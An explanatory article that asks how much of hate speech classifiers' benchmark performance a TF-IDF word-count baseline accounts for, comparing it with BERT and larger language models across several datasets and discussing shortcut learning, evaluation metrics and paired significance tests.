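# How Much of Hate Speech Detection a TF-IDF Word Baseline Explains, and What This Says About Shortcut Learning

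## Hate speech classifiers, TF-IDF and shortcut learning

Hate speech detection uses a computer to decide whether a piece of text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Social media companies want it because human moderators cannot keep up with the number of posts. The usual method is supervised learning, in which people label thousands of posts, a program learns from most of them, and researchers score the program on the rest. By 2021 the popular choice was a neural network that takes in the whole sentence, but its score may not come from understanding what sentences mean.

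Many hateful posts contain a slur, and a program can spot a slur without any grasp of meaning. In *CRUSH*, a paper that introduced a detector of the same name, Chakraborty, Dutta and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the performance comes from the "detection of isolated hateful words without any contextual information in place". They ran a baseline built on TF-IDF, a way of weighting word counts that dates from the 1970s and ignores word order. On one of their datasets, it came within about two points of BERT, a neural model from 2019. How worrying that is depends a good deal on what word counts contain, because they contain more than slurs.

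### What the labels record

Hate speech has no agreed formal definition. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) uses a similar definition and adds that the target may be a single person, if they are attacked for their actual or perceived identity. Offensive language is a much broader category that includes all kinds of rudeness and profanity. A quoted rap lyric, for example, can be full of [SLUR]s without expressing hatred of anyone. A classifier therefore has to distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones that contain the same words.

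In practice the label is a majority vote. Davidson and colleagues gathered tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of hate terms compiled by internet users, and had at least three paid workers sort each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The instructions said that a word alone, however offensive, did not determine the label. Of the resulting 24,802 tweets, 5% were labeled hate speech and 76% offensive. Every tweet in the sample contains a listed term, so a classifier can't rely on the presence of one and has to learn which terms go with which label.

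The workers did not always follow the instructions. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet labeled "hate speech" that used a [SLUR] only to protest against the word, and they suspected that workers had skimmed for bad words. Where that happened, a classifier that also relies on individual words is scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network that many users banned from Twitter had moved to. Annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. The three most common content words in the passages marked as hateful appear in 30% of the hateful posts. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) released 33,776 Gab posts, 43% of them hateful, in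 their original conversations. Ruddit (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) has 6,000 Reddit comments scored from −1 (supportive) to 1 (offensive). The scores measure offensiveness rather than hate, so results on Ruddit are only indirect evidence about hate speech detection. Chakraborty and colleagues used Ruddit, the Qian data and the Gab part of HateXplain.

HateXplain is still in use, including in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), but some of its labels are questionable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two reviewers checked the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which the paper's model disagreed with the official label. They judged 335 of them problematic, many on the border between hateful and offensive. Because they checked only disagreements, this doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Still, a model that scores around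 70% on HateXplain may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

### How TF-IDF weights words

A bag-of-words model represents a post by how often each word occurs in it and ignores where. TF-IDF adjusts those counts so that a word matters more if it is frequent in the post and rare in the collection. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give, the weight of a word t in a post d is the product of two factors:

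tf(t, d) = 1 + log₁₀ count(t, d), or 0 if the word is absent

idf(t) = log₁₀ (N / df(t))

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

Here N is the number of posts in the collection and df(t) is the number of posts that contain the word t. The first factor uses a logarithm because a word that occurs a hundred times is not a hundred times as informative as one that occurs once. The second factor is zero for words that occur in every post, since log₁₀ 1 is 0, so those words are ignored.

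Take a collection of three invented posts:

- A: "Vermin! [GROUP] are vermin!"
- B: "[GROUP] are neighbours."
- C: "Mice are vermin."

| Word | Posts with it | idf | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| vermin | 2 | 0.176 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.176 |
| [GROUP] | 2 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 |
| neighbours | 1 | 0.477 | 0 | 0.477 | 0 |
| mice | 1 | 0.477 | 0 | 0 | 0.477 |

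In post A, "vermin" occurs twice, so its first factor is 1 + 0.301 = 1.301, and its weight is 1.301 × 0.176 = 0.229. "Neighbours" and "mice" have the largest weights in the table only because they are rare. The formula does not measure hatred, and the labels are not used until the next step.

### From weights to a score

The classifier on top is often logistic regression. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the previous year's draft of the same textbook, training gives each word t a number w(t), positive if the word counts towards the label and negative if it counts against, plus one constant b. For a new post the classifier adds everything up:

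z = b + Σ w(t) × tf-idf(t, d)

It then converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and predicts "hateful" if the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero.

Suppose training gives "vermin" a weight of 6, [GROUP] 2, "mice" −1 and "neighbours" −3, with a constant of −1. Post A then scores −1 + 6 × 0.229 + 2 × 0.176 = 0.73, a probability of 0.67. Post B scores −2.08 (probability 0.11) and post C scores −0.42 (probability 0.40). All three classifications are correct. Because the score is a sum, we can see how much each word contributed. "Vermin" added 1.37 to post A's score. The identity term, meaning the neutral name of the group, also raised the score of the friendly post B by 0.35, but not enough to change its classification. Davidson and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged a real tweet that praised a film for casting an openly [GROUP] actor, apparently because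 of the identity terms in it.

A classifier that adds up single-word weights will make some errors whatever the weights are. "[GROUP] are not vermin, racists are" and "Racists are not vermin, [GROUP] are" contain the same words the same number of times, so they get the same score, though only the second is hateful toward [GROUP]. Negation causes errors even without a change in word order. "[GROUP] are vermin" is hateful and "[GROUP] are not vermin" is not, so "not" needs a negative weight. But "[GROUP] are human" is harmless and "[GROUP] are not human" is hateful, so "not" also needs a positive weight. The classifier will therefore get at least one of these four sentences wrong.

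Most published baselines are somewhat stronger than this. Qian and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words as well as single words, and Davidson and colleagues counted runs of up to three. "Not vermin" and "not human" then get their own weights, which resolves the difficulty with the four posts, but not with longer constructions such as "not, whatever you may have heard, vermin". Some systems instead count short runs of characters, so that "verm1n" still resembles "vermin". *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019), a survey of the field, lists this tolerance of odd spelling among the method's advantages. A baseline with any of these features is not strictly a bag of words, because it captures some local order.

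The choice of classifier also matters. Chakraborty and colleagues put a small two-layer network on top of their neural models, but they do not make clear whether they fed the TF-IDF vectors into the same kind of network or into something simpler. Unlike logistic regression on single words, a network with a hidden layer can respond to "not" and "vermin" in combination, although it still could not tell which came first.

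### What else gets into the counts

A TF-IDF classifier uses any word that helps, and many of the words that help have nothing to do with slurs. Hada and colleagues point out that "announcer" and "sport" are frequent in offensive tweets in some collections, as a side effect of the keywords that researchers had searched for. Authors leave traces as well. In an older Twitter collection by Waseem and Hovy, according to Qian and colleagues, nine users wrote all 1,972 of the racist tweets, so a classifier could do well there by picking up nine people's favourite subjects and the names they kept mentioning. (Mathew and colleagues replaced usernames with a placeholder, which closes off one such route.)

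A post's platform can also help a classifier predict its label. In HateXplain, 47% of the Gab posts are hateful but only 8% of the tweets, so phrases typical of Gab predict hate when the training data includes both platforms. Length can affect predictions too. Davidson and colleagues used the number of characters, words and syllables as features, along with readability and sentiment scores. Even without such features, a longer post has more non-zero weights to add up, which can affect its score unless the software rescales for length.

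The baseline in *CRUSH* therefore measures how well word counts of every sort predict the label, which is slightly different from the question it was meant to answer. Isolated hateful words are only one part of those counts. Which of the other cues are legitimate evidence is disputable, but a good TF-IDF score doesn't prove that slurs account for the result.

### Contextual models and two kinds of context

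A contextual model such as BERT starts with a vector, or list of numbers, that encodes each word or word fragment and its position. Each layer then recomputes every vector using the others in the text. After a dozen layers, "vermin" has a different vector in a post about mice than in a post about people, and "not" may have changed the vectors of the words it applies to. A small classifier then turns the result into a label.

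Before BERT is trained on labelled posts, it is also pretrained to predict hidden words from the words around them in a large body of ordinary text. This gives it information about words that never appear in the labelled posts, such as the similarity between "vermin" and "pests". TF-IDF has no information about words missing from the training posts. BERT can therefore outperform it by using the context of a sentence or just by having information about more words.

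A contextual model can use word order, but it may not. Chakraborty and colleagues inferred that BERT's predictions depended heavily on which words occurred and not on their context. Their evidence was thin, consisting of two posts that BERT misjudged and that HateLM, a version they had trained further on hateful text, got right.

"Context" has two meanings in this literature, and the *CRUSH* question does not distinguish them. Sentence context is the rest of the post, meaning the other words and their order. Conversation context lies outside the post, in the thread, the author's history or the news that day. Mishra and colleagues give a tweet from the Waseem and Hovy data that reads, after a username, 'just "her body" right?' The annotators labelled such tweets racist or sexist because they knew the wider discussion, but the dataset does not preserve that discussion, so BERT has no more access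 to it than a word counter does.

The new methods in *CRUSH* mostly use conversation context. One training step teaches the model to recognise posts by the same user. Another pushes it to give a post's neighbours in the thread, and other posts by its author, the same label as the post, on the assumption that hateful posts cluster. At test time the model receives only the post. *CRUSH* answers its own question by citing a "considerable improvement over the TF-IDF baseline", but the full system's improvement combines the effects of sentence context, conversation context and extra training on hateful text. Comparing TF-IDF with plain BERT comes closer to isolating the effect of sentence context, since neither uses the thread.

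### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of posts that the classifier gets right. It flatters a classifier when one class is rare. Take 100 invented posts, ten of them hateful:

| | Classifier: hateful | Classifier: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: hateful** | 6 | 4 |
| **Annotators: not hateful** | 6 | 84 |

Accuracy is 90%. A program that calls every post harmless also has 90%.

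F1 is calculated for one class at a time. Precision is the share of posts labeled hateful that are actually hateful, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R) (Hockenmaier, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*), which is 0.55 here. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, following the definition of macro-averaging in *Undergrad NLP* (Tsvetkov, 2024), which gives 0.74. The program that labels every post harmless gets a macro-F1 of 0.47.

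The difference is large on real data. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 in 2017 for logistic regression on TF-IDF and other features. For the hateful class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. The measure can also vary within a paper. *CRUSH* reports macro-F1 for the three-class HateXplain posts but F1 of the hateful class for the Qian data, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Ruddit has scores instead of classes, so results on it are reported as an error, such as the average distance between predicted and true scores, and lower is better.

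### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a neural network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, the network could guess reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

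Ordinary testing did not catch this because researchers usually split one collection at random into a training part and a test part. A rule that has merely memorised the training part fails on the test part, but a shortcut still works there because the cue it relies on (the metal token, the hospital's rate of disease) is equally present in both. To distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, researchers have to test the same task on data from outside the collection.

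A hate speech classifier might learn a shortcut by treating a group's name as a sign of hate, because most people who mentioned the group in its training posts were attacking it. The classifier would score well on a random tenth of the same collection, but would wrongly flag harmless posts on a forum where members of the group talk to each other. In 2021, Yin and Zubiaga reviewed studies that tested models on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and concluded that the usual test scores had severely overestimated how well models generalise.

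By the same definition, a crude rule is not a shortcut if it still works when the data change. Davidson and colleagues found that certain [SLUR]s were generally associated with hate speech, while others appeared in both hateful and merely offensive tweets. A classifier that relies on a word of the first kind may work quite well on another platform, provided people there use the word the same way.

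## Benchmark scores of TF-IDF and neural models compared

### The CRUSH results

Chakraborty and colleagues ran TF-IDF, BERT and several versions of their own system on the same test posts from three datasets. The Ruddit columns show errors, so lower is better. The first is the mean squared difference between predicted and true scores, and the second is the mean absolute difference.

| Model | HateXplain (Gab), accuracy | HateXplain (Gab), macro-F1 | Qian (Gab), accuracy | Qian (Gab), F1 of hateful class | Ruddit, squared error | Ruddit, absolute error |
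|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.634 | 0.560 | 0.899 | 0.882 | 0.113 | 0.265 |
| BERT | 0.676 | 0.638 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.104 | 0.252 |
| HateLM | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.102 | 0.247 |
| BERT + authors and threads | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.097 | 0.231 |
| CRUSH | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.092 | 0.219 |

The fourth row is plain BERT with the two training steps that use authors and threads. CRUSH applies the same two steps to HateLM, the version of BERT trained further on hateful text.

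The baseline gap is the contextual model's score minus the TF-IDF classifier's score on the same test set. For BERT, it is 7.7 points of macro-F1 on HateXplain and 2.0 points of F1 on the Qian data, where a point is 0.01. The accuracy gaps are 4.3 and 1.5 points. The HateXplain test set has about 1,000 posts and the Qian test set about 3,050, so BERT classified about 45 more posts correctly than TF-IDF on each. The paper reports a significance test for CRUSH against the strongest competing model, but none for BERT against TF-IDF. It also doesn't give the TF-IDF baseline's settings, such as vocabulary size or whether it used word pairs as features.

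Chakraborty and colleagues call the improvement over TF-IDF "considerable". That is fair for HateXplain, where CRUSH is about 11 points ahead, but a bit generous for the Qian data, where the lead is about 3 points. The description also fits poorly with their remark that BERT's predictions depend heavily on which words occur. If they are right, even the 7.7 points that BERT gains on HateXplain may come mostly from better information about individual words.

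CRUSH's lead over BERT is even harder to attribute to better sentence understanding. Adding the author and thread steps to plain BERT raises macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.638 to 0.667, which is 3.0 of the 3.7 points between BERT and CRUSH. Some of what the model learns from the author step could be users' vocabulary. Chakraborty and colleagues split the Qian posts at random, so the same user's posts can appear in both the training and test sets. They warn in their ethics section that the system might treat a dialect as a sign of hate if the only training posts in that dialect are hateful.

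The Ruddit columns are close to useless for this question. Hada and colleagues, who made the dataset, got a squared error of 0.027 with BERT, and BERT's error in the CRUSH table is almost four times as high. Ignoring the comments and always guessing the average score would give a squared error equal to the variance of the scores. In Hada and colleagues' experiment, BERT's predictions had a correlation r of 0.873 with the true scores. A model's squared error cannot be lower than (1 − r²) times the variance, so the variance is at most about 0.027 / (1 − 0.873²) = 0.113. TF-IDF's error in the CRUSH table is also 0.113. Allowing for different test sets, it seems to have learned next to nothing, and BERT only slightly more. Something probably went wrong with the data or the training. Hada and colleagues released comment IDs without the text, so anyone using Ruddit has to download the comments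 again, and some may have disappeared by then.

### BERT and older neural networks on other datasets

*Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (Malik, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest comparison, with 14 detectors run on three Twitter datasets. The first is the collection by Davidson and colleagues. The second, the Founta dataset, has about 100,000 tweets, each labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful. The third, TSA, comes from an online data science competition and has about 32,000 tweets, each labelled "racist or sexist" or "not racist or sexist".

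Three of the detectors fed TF-IDF features into a linear support vector machine (SVM, which adds up word weights much as logistic regression does), a set of decision trees or a small neural network. Three more used GloVe vectors, which are pretrained like BERT but give a word the same vector in every sentence. The other eight used BERT or a related model. On the Davidson tweets, the best TF-IDF detector had a macro-F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the best BERT-type detector. The scores were 0.64 and 0.68 on Founta, and 0.81 and 0.90 on TSA.

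Those gaps of 6, 4 and 9 points are probably somewhat too large. Malik and colleagues limited the TF-IDF vocabulary to 10,000 words to save computation, and used the software's default or recommended settings for the SVM and the trees. Comparing the best of eight contextual models with the best of three TF-IDF models also slightly favours the contextual models. The choice of classifier matters a lot. On TSA, the same TF-IDF vectors gave 0.81 with the neural network, 0.77 with the SVM and 0.76 with the trees.

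Surprisingly, no GloVe detector beat the best TF-IDF detector on any of the three datasets. One of the GloVe detectors was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, so it had access to word order. That was evidently not enough to make a difference, at least with this much training data, and BERT's advantage may come more from its much heavier pretraining.

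The results of HatEval, a 2019 contest to detect hate against immigrants and women on Twitter, are consistent with this (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*). Perelló, Tomás and colleagues (2019), in *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, entered a linear classifier with standard text features as a deliberately simple baseline, and its F1 of 72.5 in Spanish was the sixth highest. An SVM that combined word n-grams with word vectors came 23rd of 69 in English, according to *ltl.uni-due at SemEval 2019 Task 5*. In *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020), logistic regression on word n-grams beat a recurrent and a convolutional neural network on the English tweets. Both network designs predate BERT, so the result doesn't show how logistic regression compares with contextual models.

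Scores for BERT itself come from HASOC, a 2020 contest in three languages. The first task was to detect hateful or offensive posts, and the second was to sort them into finer types. *HASOCOne@FIRE-HASOC2020* (2021) reports macro-F1 scores for an SVM on TF-IDF features of word fragments and for BERT (a multilingual version for German and Hindi).

| Language | Detection, TF-IDF | Detection, BERT | Finer types, TF-IDF | Finer types, BERT |
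|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.816 | 0.883 | 0.475 | 0.544 |
| German | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.455 | 0.478 |
| Hindi | 0.597 | 0.635 | 0.368 | 0.497 |

The gap between TF-IDF and neural models ranges from 2 to 13 points. For Hindi, the models differ by 13 points in macro-F1 but by less than one point in accuracy (72.4% against 73.2%).

By far the largest dataset is MetaHate, which merges 36 earlier collections into 1.2 million comments, 21% labelled hateful and the rest not hateful. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) got an F1 of 0.838 with a TF-IDF SVM and 0.881 with BERT. Their best model, ELECTRA, reached 0.898. ELECTRA is a relative of BERT pretrained to spot words that have been swapped for others. Chapagain and colleagues first removed stop words, very common words such as "the". Standard stop-word lists often include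 "not" and "they", so the baseline may have lost some useful words.

The paper does not specify which kind of F1 it reports, but ELECTRA's error counts show that it is an average weighted by class size. ELECTRA correctly flagged 19,882 hateful comments, missed 3,393 and wrongly flagged 8,215 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 0.774 for the hateful class and 0.931 for the harmless class. The weighted average of the two is 0.898, which matches the reported score, while macro-F1 would be 0.853. The MetaHate scores therefore mostly reflect performance on harmless comments, and the 4.3-point gap between BERT and TF-IDF might well be larger in macro-F1.

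GPT-2, an early language model, had an F1 of only 0.650 on MetaHate and an accuracy of 62%, while labelling every comment harmless would have been 79% accurate. Chapagain and colleagues used the same training settings for all their neural models, and these settings presumably didn't work for GPT-2. Its low score therefore doesn't show that word counts contain more information than GPT-2 can use.

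### Larger language models

Models newer and larger than BERT have not consistently widened the gap over TF-IDF. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports F1 scores for a TF-IDF SVM of 0.80 in English, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.77 in Urdu, and gives the language models' improvements as percentages of those scores. Converted to F1 scores, the improvements put GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 0.87 in English and 0.85 in Spanish, and Qwen 2.5 72B at about 0.81 in Urdu. These gaps of about 7, 7 and 4 points are similar to those for BERT elsewhere.

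*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both the Gab posts and the Reddit comments that Qian and colleagues had collected. The baseline, Delta TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that help separate hateful from harmless training posts, and it had a macro-F1 of 0.874. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, scored 0.900, and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0.912. Google's Gemma-7B scored 0.842, below the baseline. In the CRUSH table, BERT leads TF-IDF by 2.0 points on the Gab half of this data. Four years later, the much larger gpt-oss-20b leads Delta TF-IDF by only 3.8 points on the whole.

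The main exception is Stormfront, a dataset of 10,944 sentences from a white supremacist forum, 11% of them labelled hateful. Nge and colleagues' TF-IDF baseline scored far below the neural models there, with a macro-F1 of 0.558 against 0.772 for DistilBERT and 0.815 for gpt-oss-20b.

On HateXplain, there is no clear gap between the two kinds of model. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares DistilBERT with logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of word and character n-grams. Both were trained on 5,000 HateXplain posts and tested on 1,000 others, in the usual three classes. The TF-IDF model had a macro-F1 of 0.639 and DistilBERT 0.629, a one-point difference that could easily be chance on 1,000 posts.

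GPT-6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, scored 0.604 on the same 1,000 posts with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, below both trained classifiers. The trained classifiers could learn from 5,000 examples how HateXplain's annotators tended to label posts, while Sol had a written definition of hate speech but no labelled HateXplain posts. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that it understood the posts less well than the TF-IDF model. The definition came from Davidson and colleagues because HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, and the annotators may never have seen it.

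### What the size of the gap depends on

The table below compares BERT with TF-IDF on each dataset, using DistilBERT where there is no figure for BERT. The rows run from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Dataset | Comparison by | Classes | Posts | Measure | TF-IDF | BERT or DistilBERT | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Paschalides and colleagues | 3 | 5,000 (training) | macro-F1 | 0.639 | 0.629 | −1.0 |
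| Qian, Gab | Chakraborty and colleagues | 2 | 30,500 | F1, hateful class | 0.882 | 0.902 | 2.0 |
| Qian, Gab and Reddit | Nge and colleagues | 2 | 55,111 | macro-F1 | 0.874 | 0.900 | 2.6 |
| Founta | Malik and colleagues | 4 | 100,000 | macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 4 |
| MetaHate | Chapagain and colleagues | 2 | 1.2 million | F1 weighted by class size | 0.838 | 0.881 | 4.3 |
| Davidson | Malik and colleagues | 3 | 25,000 | macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 6 |
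| HateXplain, Gab | Chakraborty and colleagues | 3 | 10,000 | macro-F1 | 0.560 | 0.638 | 7.7 |
| TSA | Malik and colleagues | 2 | 32,000 | macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Stormfront | Nge and colleagues | 2 | 10,944 | macro-F1 | 0.558 | 0.772 | 21.4 |

The gap between TF-IDF and neural models does not consistently grow with the number of classes. In the CRUSH results, it is 7.7 points with three classes and 2.0 with two, but the two largest gaps in the table are both on two-class datasets. HASOC allows a better test, because the same team attempted a coarse and a fine task in each language. Going from coarse to fine left the gap almost unchanged in English, halved it in German and more than tripled it in Hindi.

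Telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones is hard for all the models, and it lowers their scores without giving the contextual models an advantage. In the HateXplain test by Paschalides and colleagues, every model did worst on the offensive class, where F1 was 0.473 for TF-IDF and 0.448 for both DistilBERT and GPT-6 Sol. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful. TSA does not involve this distinction, yet the gap between TF-IDF and the contextual models is larger there than on the Davidson tweets, which do involve it.

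The gap between TF-IDF and pretrained models does not consistently shrink as datasets grow, though we might expect pretraining to help most when there are few labelled posts. Stormfront is small and has the largest gap, but the HateXplain comparison with only 5,000 training posts has none, and MetaHate still has a gap with more than a million comments. These datasets differ in so many other ways that a real effect of size could be hidden. A proper test would train both kinds of model on growing portions of a single dataset.

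The rarity of hateful posts and the choice of score look like more promising explanations for the gap between the models. Among the two-class datasets with a macro-F1 or hateful-class score, the gap is 2 or 3 points where hateful posts make up 43% or 36% of the data (the two Qian rows), and 9 and 21 points where they make up 7% and 11% (TSA and Stormfront). English HASOC fits this pattern less well, with a gap of nearly 7 points on test data that seems to be about evenly balanced. Malik and colleagues also report F1 weighted by class size, on which the best contextual model leads the best TF-IDF detector by only 1 or 2 points on all three of their datasets. Most of the contextual models' advantage on those datasets is in the small classes.

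On Stormfront, the TF-IDF classifier may do poorly partly because its cut-off for calling a sentence hateful is too high. Its accuracy is 89.7%, hardly better than the 89.1% for calling every sentence harmless, so it probably flags very few sentences. AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, does not depend on the cut-off. Delta TF-IDF has an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.839 for DistilBERT, 0.846 for RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained version of BERT) and 0.924 for DeBERTaV3 (a later relative). The word counts therefore rank the sentences nearly as well as DistilBERT and RoBERTa do, and a lower cut-off might recover a good part of the 21 points. However, the cut-off explanation is unconfirmed, because Nge and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding synthetic hateful examples to the training data and the baseline stayed at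 0.558.

They also report a macro-F1 of 0.982 for Delta TF-IDF on Stormfront after expanding the data with altered copies of posts, which would put it far above every neural model. That figure is hard to believe. Accuracy is also 0.982, and accuracy and macro-F1 match to three decimals on all four of the paper's datasets when the baseline uses the expanded data. We would expect this if the test data had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, but Stormfront is far from balanced. The altered copies may have been included in the test data.

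Finally, the gap depends a lot on how carefully researchers build the baseline. HateXplain appears twice in the table, with gaps of 7.7 and −1.0 points. The two comparisons differ in several ways. Chakraborty and colleagues used only the Gab posts, trained on about 8,000 of them and ran the full BERT. Paschalides and colleagues also built a better baseline, which used runs of characters as well as words, and chose its settings on separate validation posts. The better baseline may explain much of the difference, though only a rerun on identical posts could confirm this.

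A Polish example isolates the effect of the baseline's classifier more cleanly. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier that can give a text several labels, a broader task than hate speech detection. Its contextual model, a Polish relative of BERT called HerBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.911 on validation data. Logistic regression on TF-IDF weights of word and character sequences scored 0.868, so *Baszta* calls the task "largely lexical". The baseline's score may be slightly inflated, because its cut-offs were also tuned on validation data. Naive Bayes, with the same TF-IDF features and tuning, scored only 0.717. If it had been the only baseline, the reported gap would have been 19 points instead of 4.

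## What the gap between two scores can and cannot show

### Three ways to compute the share explained

Chakraborty and colleagues asked how much of the performance comes from isolated hateful words. Their results support at least three different percentages as an answer. On the Gab posts of HateXplain, TF-IDF classified 63.4% of the test posts correctly and BERT 67.6%. On the Qian data, TF-IDF's accuracy was 89.9% and BERT's was 91.4%.

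The simplest way to estimate how much word counts explain is to divide TF-IDF's accuracy by BERT's. The result is 94% on HateXplain and 98% on the Qian data, so word counts seem to explain almost all of BERT's accuracy.

We can also measure the share of TF-IDF's errors that BERT removes. On HateXplain the error rate falls from 36.6% to 32.4%, a reduction of 12%. On the Qian data it falls from 10.1% to 8.6%, a reduction of 15%. By this measure BERT adds more on the Qian data, even though the gap in accuracy is larger on HateXplain. Both calculations are correct. They rank the datasets differently because the 1.5-point gap on the Qian data is fairly large relative to an error rate of 10%, though very small relative to an accuracy of 90%.

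Neither method allows for what a program could get right without reading the posts. According to Mathew and colleagues, 5,227 of the 10,423 Gab posts with a final label are hateful, so a program that calls every post hateful has an accuracy of about 50.1%. In the Gab data of Qian and colleagues, 19,162 of 33,776 posts are harmless, and calling everything harmless gives 56.7%. A third measure subtracts this floor from both scores:

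share = (TF-IDF accuracy − floor) / (BERT accuracy − floor)

For HateXplain this is 13.2 / 17.5, or 76%, and for the Qian data 33.2 / 34.7, or 96%.

| Measure | HateXplain (Gab) | Qian (Gab) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF's accuracy as a share of BERT's | 94% | 98% |
| Share of TF-IDF's errors that BERT removes | 12% | 15% |
| TF-IDF's gain over guessing as a share of BERT's | 76% | 96% |

The third measure seems the most informative, because it gives TF-IDF no credit for posts that anyone could get right by guessing. But it still depends on arbitrary choices of metric and reference model. The HateXplain figure is 81% with macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It is 62% when CRUSH replaces BERT as the reference model, even though the posts and the TF-IDF classifier are the same. The share explained therefore falls whenever someone builds a better neural model.

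### Sampling error

All these percentages come from a limited number of test posts, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n posts is √(p(1 − p) / n). If two models are tested on separate samples of the same size, the standard error of the difference between them is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

The gap for HateXplain is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points based on about 1,000 test posts. The gap for the Qian data is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.74 points based on about 3,050 test posts. Both gaps are almost exactly two standard errors, which is about where researchers conventionally start to call a difference significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 8.4 points for HateXplain and from roughly zero to 2.9 points for the Qian data.

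The share explained is just as uncertain. If we hold TF-IDF's accuracy fixed and vary the HateXplain gap over its interval, the third measure falls from 99% to 61%.

### Why the test should be paired

That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models classified the same posts. Some posts are easy for any classifier and some are hopeless for all of them, and neither kind helps to tell two models apart. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of how often language experiments are too small, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice here. It uses only the posts on which exactly one model is right. If b is the number that only BERT gets right and c the number that only TF-IDF gets right, the statistic is

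χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Its square root can be read like a number of standard errors. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if a coin toss decided each of these posts.

Here are two invented outcomes on 1,000 posts. In both, TF-IDF has an accuracy of 80% and BERT 81%.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 700 |
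| Only TF-IDF right | 0 | 100 |
| Only BERT right | 10 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 190 | 90 |

In outcome 1, all ten disagreements favour BERT. A fair coin would produce a split that one-sided about once in 500 tries, so BERT's lead is almost certainly real. In outcome 2, the split is 110 to 100, which a fair coin would often produce. An unpaired test cannot distinguish these outcomes because it uses only the two accuracies. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, states that the paired test is more powerful because it controls for item difficulty.

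In the CRUSH results, b − c is about 43 for HateXplain and 45 for the Qian data, but the paper doesn't give b and c separately. If the two models made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 450 HateXplain posts, and 43 / √450 is again about 2. But models trained on the same posts usually share many errors. If they disagreed on only 200 posts, the result would be 3.0 for HateXplain and 3.2 for the Qian data. BERT's lead is therefore probably real on both datasets, though confirming it requires the individual predictions. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the significance of CRUSH's results with a Mann-Whitney U test, which is designed for two separate samples.

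Detecting small gaps requires much larger test sets than these. Card and colleagues use the common rule that an experiment should have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 1,000 posts and 200 disagreements between the models, the difference would have to be about 4 points to meet that rule. Paschalides and colleagues found that TF-IDF led DistilBERT by one point on HateXplain, which is far below that. Card and colleagues also warn that when a small experiment does find a significant difference, the measured difference tends to be larger than the real one.

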